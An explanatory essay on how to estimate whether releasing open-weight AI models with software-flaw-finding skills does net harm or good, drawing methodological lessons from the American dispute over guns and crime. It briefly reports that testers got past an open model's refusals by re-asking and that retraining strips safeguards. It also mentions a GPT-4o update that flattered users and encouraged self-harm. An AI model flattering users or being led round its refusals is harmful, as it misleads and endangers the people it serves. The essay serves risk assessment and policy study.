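# Estimating the net harm or benefit of releasing dual-use AI capabilities

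## Dual-use releases and the firearm dispute: background

A dual-use capability can serve both protective and harmful ends. Finding flaws in software is a clear example. Most large programs contain mistakes that let an outsider do something the makers never intended, such as reading other people's files or taking over the machine. Someone who finds such a mistake can report it so that the maintainers repair it, or use it to break in. The search is much the same either way. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes both outcomes. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that helps security researchers look for unknown flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025, and similar tools may help attackers find ways to break in.

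A developer that has trained a model with a dual-use capability has to decide who may use it and on what terms. Estimating the net harm or benefit of an open release means comparing the harm with the release to the harm there would have been without it. There is still little evidence on this for AI. American researchers have argued over the same kind of question about guns and crime since the 1990s, and their methods and mistakes are well documented.

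### Open models, closed models and safeguards

An AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine the model's output for a given input. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. People can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, such as a chat application or a programming interface, so the developer can monitor their use and cut them off. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of access levels: models that no outsider can use, models behind an application, models that outside programs can query, models that customers can partly retrain through the developer's service, and models with downloadable weights. A few developers also publish the training code and data, and only their models fit the term "open source" well. Meta's Llama models, for example, have downloadable weights but a restrictive licence and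 no training code.

Safeguards are the measures that keep a model from helping with harm. Many of them, such as input and output filters, logs that reveal suspicious use, and account bans, depend on controlling access to the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives these up for every copy it does not host. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in the published weights, but users can train it away. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warns in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that a few dozen training examples and some minutes of work undo even the current methods for making models resist tampering. Sometimes users don't need to retrain the model at all. When AISI tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight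 Models on Cyber?*, the model occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

The most durable option is to keep harmful material out of the training data. Working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, AISI found this more than ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences that developers add afterwards. The approach is less suitable for flaw-finding, because a model that has learned nothing about how break-ins work is of little use to the people trying to prevent them.

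### Five properties of open-weight models

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) identifies five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. Each property helps some people protect software and others attack it, usually in the same way.

Releasing a model's weights gives more people access to its capabilities. Volunteers who maintain a small but widely used piece of software can search it for flaws without a contract or anyone's approval, and so can a criminal group. Developers can set conditions on who may use the weights but have little means of enforcing them. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in early 2023, and copies were soon circulating freely. The skill required and the cost of computing still keep some people out, although the cost has become small. On security tasks that both models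 solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

**Customisation.** If a model's weights are released, a hospital's engineers can retrain it on the obscure software that runs their equipment, which no large developer would bother to do. An attacker can use the same techniques to remove the model's refusals or specialise it in breaking that equipment.

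A bank that wants to check confidential code may be legally barred from sending it to another company's servers, or may consider doing so too risky. It can instead check the code with an open-weight model on its own machines. An intruder can also run such a model locally, which keeps stolen code and notes on how to exploit it private.

Developers regularly retire closed models, which forces security teams that built their checks around them to start again. A team that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using the same model, and researchers can use it to repeat each other's experiments. But the developer cannot recall those copies if a dangerous ability comes to light after release. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but that motivated users find a copy elsewhere. Releasing a safer version does not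 help much either, since nobody has to install it.

The benefit of weak monitoring is the least obvious, and it overlaps with the benefit of running a model locally. Users of a closed service expose their questions to the provider, and a company's questions can reveal which systems it is worried about, which is sensitive information. With open weights, no provider sees the questions, but there is a risk that nobody notices an attack in preparation. Weak monitoring also makes the effects of a release harder to estimate, because the developer can't see either harmful or protective use.

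Both camps in the release debate can point to the same facts. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the case for openness is that broad access lets more researchers audit systems and find vulnerabilities together. The paper still concludes that open weights favour attackers, because the weights are less protected and no one can recall them. These considerations are not quantified, so they cannot settle which effect is larger.

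### Net effect and counterfactual

The net effect of a release is the harm it prevents minus the harm it causes. Estimating either requires comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the release. Using the period before the release as the baseline instead can make a harmful release look beneficial, or the reverse.

Suppose that attackers broke into 1,000 organisations through software flaws in the year before a release, and into 1,200 in the year after. The extra 200 look like the price of openness. But attackers were already getting better tools from other sources, and without the release they would have managed 1,300. The released model made possible 150 break-ins that would not otherwise have happened. It also helped defenders repair flaws that would have led to 250. The year's total is then

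1,300 + 150 − 250 = 1,200,

and the net effect is 250 − 150 = 100 break-ins prevented, in a year when break-ins rose by a fifth. With different numbers the trap works the other way round, and harm falls in a year when the release did net damage.

Only two of these figures, the 1,000 and the 1,200, would appear in any record. An investigator might correctly trace all 150 additional attacks to the model and name every victim, and still not know whether the release did more harm than good.

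There are two ways to reach the missing number. Writing *P* for harm prevented, *C* for harm caused, *Y*₁ for the total that occurred and *Y*₀ for the total that would have occurred without the release, the net effect is

*P* − *C* = *Y*₀ − *Y*₁.

A researcher can count the prevented and caused harms one by one (the left side) or estimate the counterfactual total without examining individual incidents (the right side). Counting incidents requires judging what would have happened in each case, while estimating the total requires a believable stand-in for a world that nobody observed. The example also treats every break-in as equally harmful, although a break-in at a hospital can do more harm than one elsewhere.

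If an AI model were not released, its capabilities would usually still be available, because other models and tools already exist and more keep arriving. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask only about "marginal risk", the risk a release adds to what is already there. In mid-2026, AISI measured the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a level of ability after a closed model reaches it, at four to seven months for security tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

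The people a release affects also differ in what they would have had without it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, separates three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, may steal weights or turn to a foreign model, so a release may give them little that is new. Opportunists, who attack when it takes little money or effort, gain nearly the whole capability from a release. Defenders are scattered, and many lack the alternatives open to sophisticated attackers, so withholding a model can delay them longer than it delays a state agency. Commey notes that this alone does not make release the better choice, since misuse by opportunists or an irreversible loss may outweigh the gain to defenders.

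### The firearm dispute

Guns raise the same accounting problem. In 2000, more than 48,000 people in the United States suffered nonfatal gunshot wounds and more than 10,000 were murdered with a firearm, according to the National Research Council's expert committee report *Firearms and Violence* (2005). Gun suicides outnumbered gun homicides. Some of those killed would have died by other means anyway, and Americans also use guns to frighten off or stop criminals, but no one knows how often either happens. *Firearms and Violence* treats it as an empirical matter whether defensive gun use and concealed-weapons laws produce "net social benefits or net social costs". Most of the argument since the 1990s has been about two questions.

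One disputed question is how often guns protect people. A defensive gun use is an incident in which a person uses or shows a gun to protect against a crime. In 1995, the criminologists Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz argued that such incidents are very common, based on a telephone survey in which interviewers asked adults about them directly. David McDowall and colleagues argued for a far lower figure, using the government's National Crime Victimization Survey, whose interviewers ask about self-defence only when people first report a crime against them. The two sets of estimates differ by a factor of more than twenty. Much of the later debate was about misreporting. Kleck argued that people hide incidents of doubtful legality from government interviewers. The public-health researcher David Hemenway replied that when an event is rare, even a small share of mistaken or boastful answers can inflate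 the count. The economists Philip Cook and Jens Ludwig suspected that respondents were including incidents from before the period in question. The National Research Council also pointed out that researchers had not agreed on whether a defensive use must respond to a crime in progress or may also prevent one.

The other question is whether right-to-carry laws raise or lower crime. These laws, also called "shall-issue" laws, require state officials to grant a concealed-handgun permit to any applicant who meets set criteria. Supporters argue that criminals hold back when any potential victim may be armed. Opponents answer that criminals may respond by arming themselves, and that more guns in public mean more accidents and more arguments that end in shooting. The National Academies' *Right-to-Carry Laws*, a chapter of *Firearms and Violence*, counts eight states with such laws before 1977, ten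 more that adopted them by 1992 and another sixteen by 1999. Because states adopted the laws at different times, researchers could use states that had not yet adopted them to estimate what might have happened without the laws in states that had. A writer for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, called this in many ways the perfect "natural experiment", meaning that events had sorted places into groups much as an experimenter would, but conceded that twenty-five years of studies had not resolved the question.

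John Lott and David Mustard, then at the University of Chicago, began the statistical work on right-to-carry laws in 1997, and Lott later argued in a series of publications that the laws substantially reduce violent crime. Carlisle Moody and others supported that conclusion with their own analyses. Dan Black and Daniel Nagin, Mark Duggan, and later Ian Ayres and John Donohue argued that the conclusion depended on which places, years and statistical adjustments a researcher chose. The National Research Council's committee sided with neither group. The press release for its December 2004 report was headlined *Data on Firearms and Violence Too Weak to Settle Policy Debates*. One committee member, the political scientist James Q. Wilson, dissented over the laws' effect on homicide.

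The research organisation RAND has since reviewed the literature repeatedly, and by *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) it considered the evidence unfavourable to the laws. The last scheduled edition of its review, published in January (RAND, 2026), draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first, but its editors still see many areas without rigorous research. The original opponents have also kept arguing. The Independence Institute's *Social Science on the Right to Bear Arms*, written from the gun-rights side, recounts that when the Supreme Court heard a challenge to New York's restrictive carry law, Lott's research centre and Moody filed a brief disputing the research that Donohue and others had put before the court. Meanwhile, many states have dropped the permit requirement, and the Rockefeller Institute's *Guns in Public* describes "permitless carry" as now the most common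 type of concealed-carry law, with much less research on it.

These two questions correspond to the two sides of the equation above. Surveys of defensive gun use are meant to count prevented harm directly. Studies of carry laws estimate what the crime rate would have been without the laws, rather than counting individual incidents.

### What makes guns a useful comparison

The comparison is about methods and implies nothing about whether AI models are weapons or whether governments should restrict them. The National Research Council set a similar limit on *Firearms and Violence*, stating that the report was neither for nor against gun control.

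Honest estimation is hard in both cases for similar reasons. Many of the benefits of firearms are private, since the owner gains protection or the use of a gun for hunting, while strangers bear much of the harm. Similarly, the person who runs an AI model can benefit while someone else's machine is attacked with it, although a repaired software flaw also protects every other user of the program. Both disputes also involve groups with strong interests in the outcome. Opposition from interest groups led to legal limits on collecting information about gun ownership, and a federal act of 1986 forbids the government to set up a registry of firearms or their owners. AI developers have money at stake in the choice between open and closed release, and Commey models a private laboratory as weighing its profit against only the share of the harm it bears itself.

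The data are poor in both fields. Researchers do not know exactly who owns which guns or how the owners use them, partly because of legal restrictions and partly because people are reluctant to answer. The use of open-weight models is hard to track because a copy on a private computer sends no record to anyone. Firearm researchers do have the advantage of decades of annual crime figures and dozens of states that changed their laws in different years. An open-weight release, by contrast, reaches every state and country at once, and another model may replace it within a few months.

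## Choosing what the release is compared with

Withholding a model is only one alternative to publishing its weights. A developer can also publish them later, offer access through a monitored service, or stage the release by giving the model to a small group first and widening access in steps. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers are often choosing between release channels rather than deciding whether to release at all. The Chinese developer Z.ai, one of the framework's two sponsors, staged the release of its GLM-5.3 model, with security partners testing it before the weights came out.

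Whether an open release does net good depends on which of these it replaces. Write *P*ᵣ and *C*ᵣ for the harm prevented and caused under the release, and *P*ₐ and *C*ₐ for the same two amounts under the alternative. All four need the same reference point, here a world in which the developer keeps the model to itself. The net effect of choosing the release over the alternative is then

E[*P*ᵣ − *C*ᵣ] − E[*P*ₐ − *C*ₐ].

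E is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by how likely each is. The developer needs it because they must decide before any of the outcomes occur. If the alternative is no release, *P*ₐ and *C*ₐ are both zero and only the first term remains.

### One release against three alternatives

A hypothetical developer has a model that finds flaws in software. The developer expects an immediate open release to prevent 400 break-ins over the next year and cause 300, a net reduction of 100. A monitored service would prevent only 250, because some defenders may not send their code to another company, but it would cause only 50. An open release after six months, with no access before then, would prevent and cause half as many break-ins over the year as an immediate open release.

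| Alternative | Prevented | Caused | Net effect of the alternative | Immediate open release compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 − 0 = +100 |
| Open release after six months | 200 | 150 | 50 | 100 − 50 = +50 |
| Service only | 250 | 50 | 200 | 100 − 200 = −100 |

Two people can accept every figure in this table and still disagree about whether the release is harmful, because one compares it with withholding and the other with a monitored service. A staged release, with six months of monitored service and then publication, would have a net effect of 100 + 50 = 150. Immediate release is 50 break-ins worse than that, even before counting the flaws that defenders repair during the first six months.

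The service's estimated net effect depends heavily on how well monitoring works. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safer. Searching code for flaws is not misuse in itself, so the provider has to guess what each customer intends. If 150 break-ins got past the monitoring instead of 50, the service's net effect would fall to 100, no better than open release. With these numbers, anyone who favours the service has to show that it stops more than half of the break-ins that open release would cause.

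The row for no release also depends on the assumption that nobody else publishes anything similar during the year. If a rival published an equally capable model after six months, withholding would have the same effect as a six-month delay, and the advantage of immediate release would shrink from 100 to 50.

A one-year table leaves out the value of being able to wait and reconsider, which only the more cautious options preserve. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month.

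### Three quantities in the gun dispute

Researchers and advocates in the gun dispute have often similarly confused three different quantities: the effect of carry laws, the effect of more guns and the effect of having a gun during an attack.

The effect of a right-to-carry law is the difference between a state's crime under the law and its crime under the previous rules, when people already kept guns at home and some carried them, legally or not. The effect of more guns is the difference in crime between higher and lower levels of gun ownership. These effects are distinct because a law can change who carries without changing how many guns people own, and ownership can rise while the law stays the same. The effect of having a gun during an attack is the difference between what happens to a victim who resists with a gun and what would have happened if the same victim had run, shouted or complied.

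These effects can have opposite signs. Armed victims might escape injury more often, while a carry law might lead people to leave more guns in parked cars, where thieves find them. Guns could then help victims even if the law increases violent crime. A law might also deter criminals without any victim ever drawing a gun. Most of the statistics in John Lott's 1998 book *More Guns, Less Crime* concern carry laws rather than the number of guns.

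The alternative to a carry law has also changed. Most early studies estimated the effect of replacing a stricter system with a right-to-carry law, so their estimates don't show legislatures what dropping the permit requirement would do.

All three quantities have counterparts in AI: the effect of one developer's release, the effect of capable models becoming common, and the effect of having a model at hand while attacking or defending a system. A controlled trial can measure the third. For example, people may break into a test system faster with a model than with the best alternative, and this difference is known as uplift. But the effect of a release depends on whether attackers would have had a similar model anyway, which such a trial can't measure.

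Choosing a comparison is harder for an AI release than for a carry law. The obvious alternative to a carry law is the law already in force, which a legislature can restore by repealing the new one. There are several alternatives to a release, none of them the natural default, and publishing the weights permanently rules out all of them.

### The six steps of the marginal-risk framework

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing what an open model adds to existing risk. They applied these steps to cases including automated detection of software vulnerabilities.

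1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst states who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. For flaw-finding, the attackers range from lone hackers to state agencies.
2. **Describe the existing risk without open models.** Attackers had automated tools long before language models. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program malformed input until it fails.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Defenders run the same tools on their own software, layer their protections so that a single flaw is not enough, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
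4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated flaw-finding with an open model.
5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** Researchers had already used language models to extend the reach of a popular fuzzer, so defenders could benefit from the same advance.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers, and would spend money on using them.

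Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low for finding software flaws but considerable for faked sexual images of real people. Users could adapt open image models to depict a particular victim, and there was plenty of evidence that they were doing so.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different threat, and found only one complete. Four of the seven, including the one on cyberattacks, had no evidence of what open models added to existing tools. The cyberattack study also left out the existing risk and its own uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues said that the incomplete studies did not on their own establish an increase in risk, but did not call them wrong. Those studies did not establish that there was no increase, either.

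The low rating for flaw-finding applies to the models of early 2024, and open models have since become far better at the task. A more lasting limitation, which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, is that the framework has no method for weighing the benefits of a release against its risks and leaves out what is lost by not releasing. In the notation above, it helps an analyst estimate *C*ᵣ and *C*ₐ but helps little with *P*ᵣ and *P*ₐ, so an assessment that follows all six steps is still only half of a net estimate.

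### Disagreement about the baseline

Developers have adopted the idea of marginal risk without agreeing on what to measure it against. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds of baseline in use: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. The choice can greatly change the result. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts from a world in which attackers make no significant use of AI, then estimates the risk if every attacker in a scenario uses it fully. This is a sensible way to study the effect of AI as a whole on cybercrime, but it would greatly overstate the effect of adding one more model to a world that already has many.

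The workshop paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes baselines without modern AI from baselines that include the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers' safety policies do not consistently specify which kind they use. A developer could truthfully report that the same model raises some risk by 30% compared with 2023 and by 1% compared with last month.

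Comparing a release with a competitor's model needs particular care. By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to such comparisons in some form. The usual reasoning is that if a similar model with weaker safeguards is already available, relaxing one's own safeguards changes little. According to Williams and colleagues, this holds for misuse only if attackers know about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

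Publishing weights is an extreme way of relaxing safeguards, so the same conditions apply. An opportunist may have heard only of the most famous model, or may find the existing open model too awkward to run. A more skilled attacker might use one model to find flaws and another to write the code that exploits them. A similar existing model therefore reduces the marginal risk of a release but will seldom eliminate it.

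### Small increases over ten releases

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises a different objection to marginal risk, which is that the increase from each release may look acceptable while the total increase becomes large. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same point about open-weight models and calls judging each release only against the previous one a "slippery slope".

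A simple sequence shows when this happens. Suppose attackers break into 1,000 organisations a year, and developers accept any release that raises the current total by less than 5%. Ten releases follow. Each raises the total by 4%, after subtracting the break-ins it prevents, so each one passes. The yearly total at the end is

1,000 × 1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1,480.

Break-ins have risen by almost half without any release breaking the rule. The first release added 40 break-ins a year and the tenth added 57, although both count as 4% increases. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms for this reason. If developers had measured every release against the original 1,000, the second would have failed, since it brought the total to 1,082. Yearly totals also vary for many other reasons, so a 4% rise would be hard to notice in the records.

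Each of the ten estimates was still correct, and together they add up to the 480 extra break-ins. The mistake was in the rule, which treated each small net harm as no harm. Likewise, ten releases that each cut break-ins by 4% would bring the total down to about 665, and a developer who dismissed each cut as negligible would miss a large benefit. The objection is a good reason to keep a running total, but it does not show that open releases are harmful.

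Overlapping releases cause a more serious problem, because the separate estimates do not sum to the releases' combined effect. Suppose two developers are about to publish equivalent models. Either model alone would lead to 100 more break-ins, and both would also lead to 100, since attackers need only one. Each developer takes the other's release as given and correctly calculates that its own adds nothing. The two estimates sum to zero, yet there would be 100 fewer break-ins if neither published. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies include their competitors' expected systems in the baseline, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

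Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who developed a disease after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. The worker would have become ill even without any one of the mines, but courts in some places would hold every owner liable.

A developer deciding about one release needs to compare it with the world as it is now, because a baseline fixed in the past would attribute harm from the first nine releases to the tenth. Regulators, and developers setting a policy for many releases, also need a fixed baseline because, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) correctly points out, a shifting one can hide a rise in total risk. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend periodically reviewing whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

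### Measuring how far open models trail

If open-weight models match a closed model soon after it appears, publishing the closed model's weights would make the capability openly available only a little earlier. The most direct measurement of this lag is AISI's July 2026 study, which put it at four to seven months for security tasks. The testers gave open and closed models the same problems, matched each open model with a closed one that performed about as well, and counted the months between their release dates.

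The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as working out what an unfamiliar program does or breaking into a website. Of these, 18 suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and 8 needed an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as two closed models from February, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months before it.

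The upper figure comes from simulated networks, where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. One imitates a company with about 20 machines and takes 32 steps, for which AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that had not been among the best for security work. The range of four to seven months therefore applies to the leading open model, and others may be further behind.

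A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' list prices.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few networks. The networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. When a model stalls, the testers can't tell whether it lacked the security skill for that step or lost track of a long plan. They also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The earlier figure of six to ten months comes from internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. AISI does not treat the narrowing as a forecast. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in April 2026, and the study could not show how soon open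 models would follow.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result for GLM-5.2 with largely different tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its security skills matched those of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months, and its overall capabilities matched those of GPT-5.2, a lag of six months. The leading closed models had improved considerably in those four months. On a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

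CAISI's results also show that the estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of test. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a public set of software repair problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On CAISI's own unpublished programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, well below even Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The two tests have different scales, so the gaps are not directly comparable. But developers can tune a model to public problems, deliberately or not, so a lag estimated only from such problems may be too short.

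### OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss

The baseline changed while OpenAI was preparing to publish gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model would substantially advance what open models could do in dangerous areas of biology. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the main comparison at first was with DeepSeek R1-0528. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had deliberately retrained for harmful use, and found it generally better than the DeepSeek model. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, two more open models, came out partway through the work. OpenAI added them to the comparison and found that no open model was consistently the best. It concluded that publishing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the frontier, a conclusion that would have been harder to defend using only the original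 baseline.

The comparison was also uneven. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained their own model, gpt-oss, for harm and gave it a web browser, but did not retrain the three rivals. They acknowledge that this underestimates the worst the rivals could do, which makes gpt-oss look riskier by comparison than it was. When they tested the ordinary gpt-oss without a browser, another open model scored at or near its level on most of the tests. The exception was a new test of correcting laboratory procedures, on which gpt-oss clearly beat all three rivals.

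Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 with its refusals removed as their closed baseline, an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from the service. The comparison with this baseline corresponds to the alternative of offering the model only as a service, while the comparison with open rivals corresponds to withholding it when other open models already exist.

In cybersecurity, a version of gpt-oss retrained for hacking scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges. None of the models OpenAI tested completed any of its five simulated-network exercises, even with hints. Less than a year later, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 through the first 11 steps of AISI's 32-step attack. The exercises differ, so the results can't be compared directly. But the 2025 finding can't replace an assessment of a newer model, because both the models under review and those already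 available have changed.

### Why the lag in use may differ

A benchmark lag measures the time between two releases with similar scores. The effect of a release depends on when people start using the capability, and that can be earlier or later than one would predict from the scores.

Lower cost can shorten the lag. An attacker could make about 70 network runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. An attacker who needs only one success may prefer many cheap attempts to a single better one, although repetition won't help if the model always stalls at the same step. Users also keep improving open models after release by retraining them or building better tools around them. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend assessing the most a well-resourced user could get out of the weights, rather than the model as published.

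Hardware requirements, by contrast, limit who can misuse a model. Tse and colleagues expect the risk from the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, who have the computers and expertise to run and retrain them. A model that does well in a simulation may still fail on a real network, where people are watching for attacks. Scores for partial progress can also mislead, because a model that completes 31 of an attack's 32 steps scores much higher than one that completes 20, but neither has finished the attack.

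The lag also differs between groups, because they do not take up models at the same speed. As a rough guide,

lag in use = benchmark lag + take-up time for the open model − take-up time for the closed one.

Suppose the benchmark lag is five months. Opportunistic attackers need four months to get useful help from the closed model, because its safeguards get in the way, but only two with the open one, so their lag is 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 months. A hospital can start using the closed service after one month but needs eight to set up an open model on its own machines, so its lag is 5 + 8 − 1 = 12 months. Another hospital is not allowed to send its code to an outside service, so it cannot use the closed model and the lag does not apply to it. These adoption times are invented. AISI and CAISI measured what models can do in tests, but the time attackers and defenders take to adopt them has yet to be measured.

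## Counting defensive gun uses

The dispute over how often guns protect people rests mainly on two surveys from the early 1990s. One produced an estimate of about 2.5 million defensive gun uses a year, and the other about 116,000.

### How the two surveys worked

The high figure comes from *Armed Resistance to Crime* (Kleck and Gertz, 1995), which reports a telephone survey of 4,977 adults designed to measure armed self-defence. Between February and April 1993, interviewers called random numbers in 48 states. They asked every respondent whether anyone in the household had "used a gun, even if it was not fired, for self-protection" or to protect property in the past five years. The survey excluded police, military and security work, as well as uses against animals. Interviewers then asked people who answered yes up to nineteen questions about what had happened and when.

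Kleck and Gertz counted an incident only if the respondent had confronted another person, could name a crime that seemed to be under way, and had at least mentioned the gun as a threat. They obtained 222 reports covering five years and all household members. The headline estimate uses only people who reported using a gun themselves in the past twelve months. After adjustment for the oversampling of men and of the South and West, they made up 1.33% of the sample, or about 66 people. The country had about 190 million adults, and 1.33% of them is about 2.5 million, so each of the 66 represented about 38,000 adults. Leaving out doubtful cases lowered the estimate to 2.2 million. Sampling error could move the higher estimate to roughly 1.9 or 3.1 million, still far above 116,000.

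The low figure comes from the National Crime Victimization Survey. Census Bureau staff interview about 100,000 people aged 12 and over, and return to the same households in later rounds. They first ask whether the person has suffered any of several crimes in the past six months, including assault, rape, burglary and car theft. They ask only people who report a crime whether there was "anything you did or tried to do about the incident". The interviewer doesn't mention guns, so a victim who used one has to volunteer this. From the 1993 and 1994 interviews, McDowall and colleagues estimated 116,398 defensive gun uses a year. McDowall and Wiersema (1994), in *Incidence of Defensive Firearm Use by US Crime Victims, 1987 Through 1990*, had estimated an average of 64,615 a year from an older version of the survey.

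The surveys also had different response rates. About 95% of eligible households cooperated with the government's interviewers. Kleck and Gertz completed interviews on 61% of the eligible calls that a person answered, but the National Research Council calculated that the rate could be as low as 14% if every unanswered number belonged to an eligible household. No one knows whether the people who didn't answer or who hung up had used guns defensively more or less often than those who were interviewed.

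### The false-positive calculation

A false positive is a person who reports a defensive gun use but did not have one in the period in question, and a false negative is a person who had one but does not report it. Hemenway's objection about rare events depends on the fact that few people in the sample had a defensive gun use, so nearly everyone could be a false positive and hardly anyone could be a false negative.

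Let *p* be the true share of people who used a gun defensively in the past year, *s* the share of those people who report it, and *f* the share of everyone else who report a use wrongly. The share that the survey records is then

*m* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

Suppose the victimisation survey's figure of about 116,000 uses is right. Among 190 million adults, that makes *p* roughly 0.06%, or 3 people in a sample of 5,000. Suppose also that all three report their experience truthfully, so *s* is 1. To reach the 66 positives that Kleck and Gertz recorded, 63 of the other 4,997 respondents would have to answer wrongly, a false-positive rate of 1.26%. The estimate would then be 22 times too high, even though almost 99% of people without a defensive gun use answered correctly.

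The same error rate distorts an estimate very little when the thing counted is common. Suppose 2,000 of the 5,000 respondents have a gun at home, and 1.26% of the other 3,000 wrongly say they do.

| | Used a gun defensively in the past year | Has a gun at home |
|---|---|---|
| True cases in 5,000 | 3 | 2,000 |
| False positives at 1.26% | 63 | 38 |
| Cases recorded | 66 | 2,038 |
| Recorded cases divided by true cases | 22 | 1.02 |

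This is why a polling firm can measure gun ownership fairly well with methods that may fail badly for defensive gun use. Concealment, by contrast, affects the count of gun owners more. If half of the true cases in each column went unreported, the survey would miss one or two defensive users and a thousand gun owners.

Honest respondents can produce false positives by misdating real events. Someone who chased off a burglar fourteen months ago may remember it as more recent and report it when asked about the past twelve months. Survey researchers call this telescoping. When the Census Bureau interviewed crime victims identified from police files, respondents moved 21% of crimes from one or two months before the recall period into it. Kleck and Gertz calculated that telescoping on this scale would lower their estimate only to 2.1 million, and they expected forgetting to outweigh it. The victimisation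 survey is partly protected because interviewers who return to a household can discard incidents they recorded last time.

Hemenway's calculation shows that a small error rate could produce the whole gap between the surveys. It doesn't show that it did. In their reply, Kleck and Gertz (1997), in *The Illegitimacy of One-Sided Speculation*, objected that Hemenway had assumed a tiny true rate and an error rate large enough to swamp it, and so had assumed the conclusion. They offered different numbers for a sample of 5,000: 96 people with a genuine use, of whom 48 conceal it, and 10 false positives. The true rate would then be 1.92%, well above what a survey would record. (They give the recorded rate as 1.32%, but 48 plus 10 is 58 people, or 1.16%.)

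Both sets of numbers are possible. A survey's estimate is too high whenever false positives outnumber false negatives (*f* × (1 − *p*) > (1 − *s*) × *p*). If 1% of adults used a gun and half of them hid it, a false-positive rate just above 0.5% would make the estimate too high. The dispute therefore depends on whether the false-positive rate is nearer to 0.2% or to 1.3%, which nobody has measured.

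### Would people hide a defensive gun use?

Kleck and Gertz argue that concealment is the larger problem, especially in the government's survey. Its interviewers work for the Department of Justice and know each respondent's name and address. In 1992, 88% of the violent crimes that people reported to them had happened away from the victim's home, in places where having a gun was usually a crime at the time. Interviewers also ask where the incident happened before they ask about self-protection, so a victim who has just described a robbery in a car park would often be confessing to an offence by mentioning a gun. Kleck and Gertz's own interviewers did not know respondents' identities, and nearly all of them remembered respondents who fell silent, asked why the interviewer wanted to know, and then answered no. Only one interviewer suspected a respondent of making up an incident.

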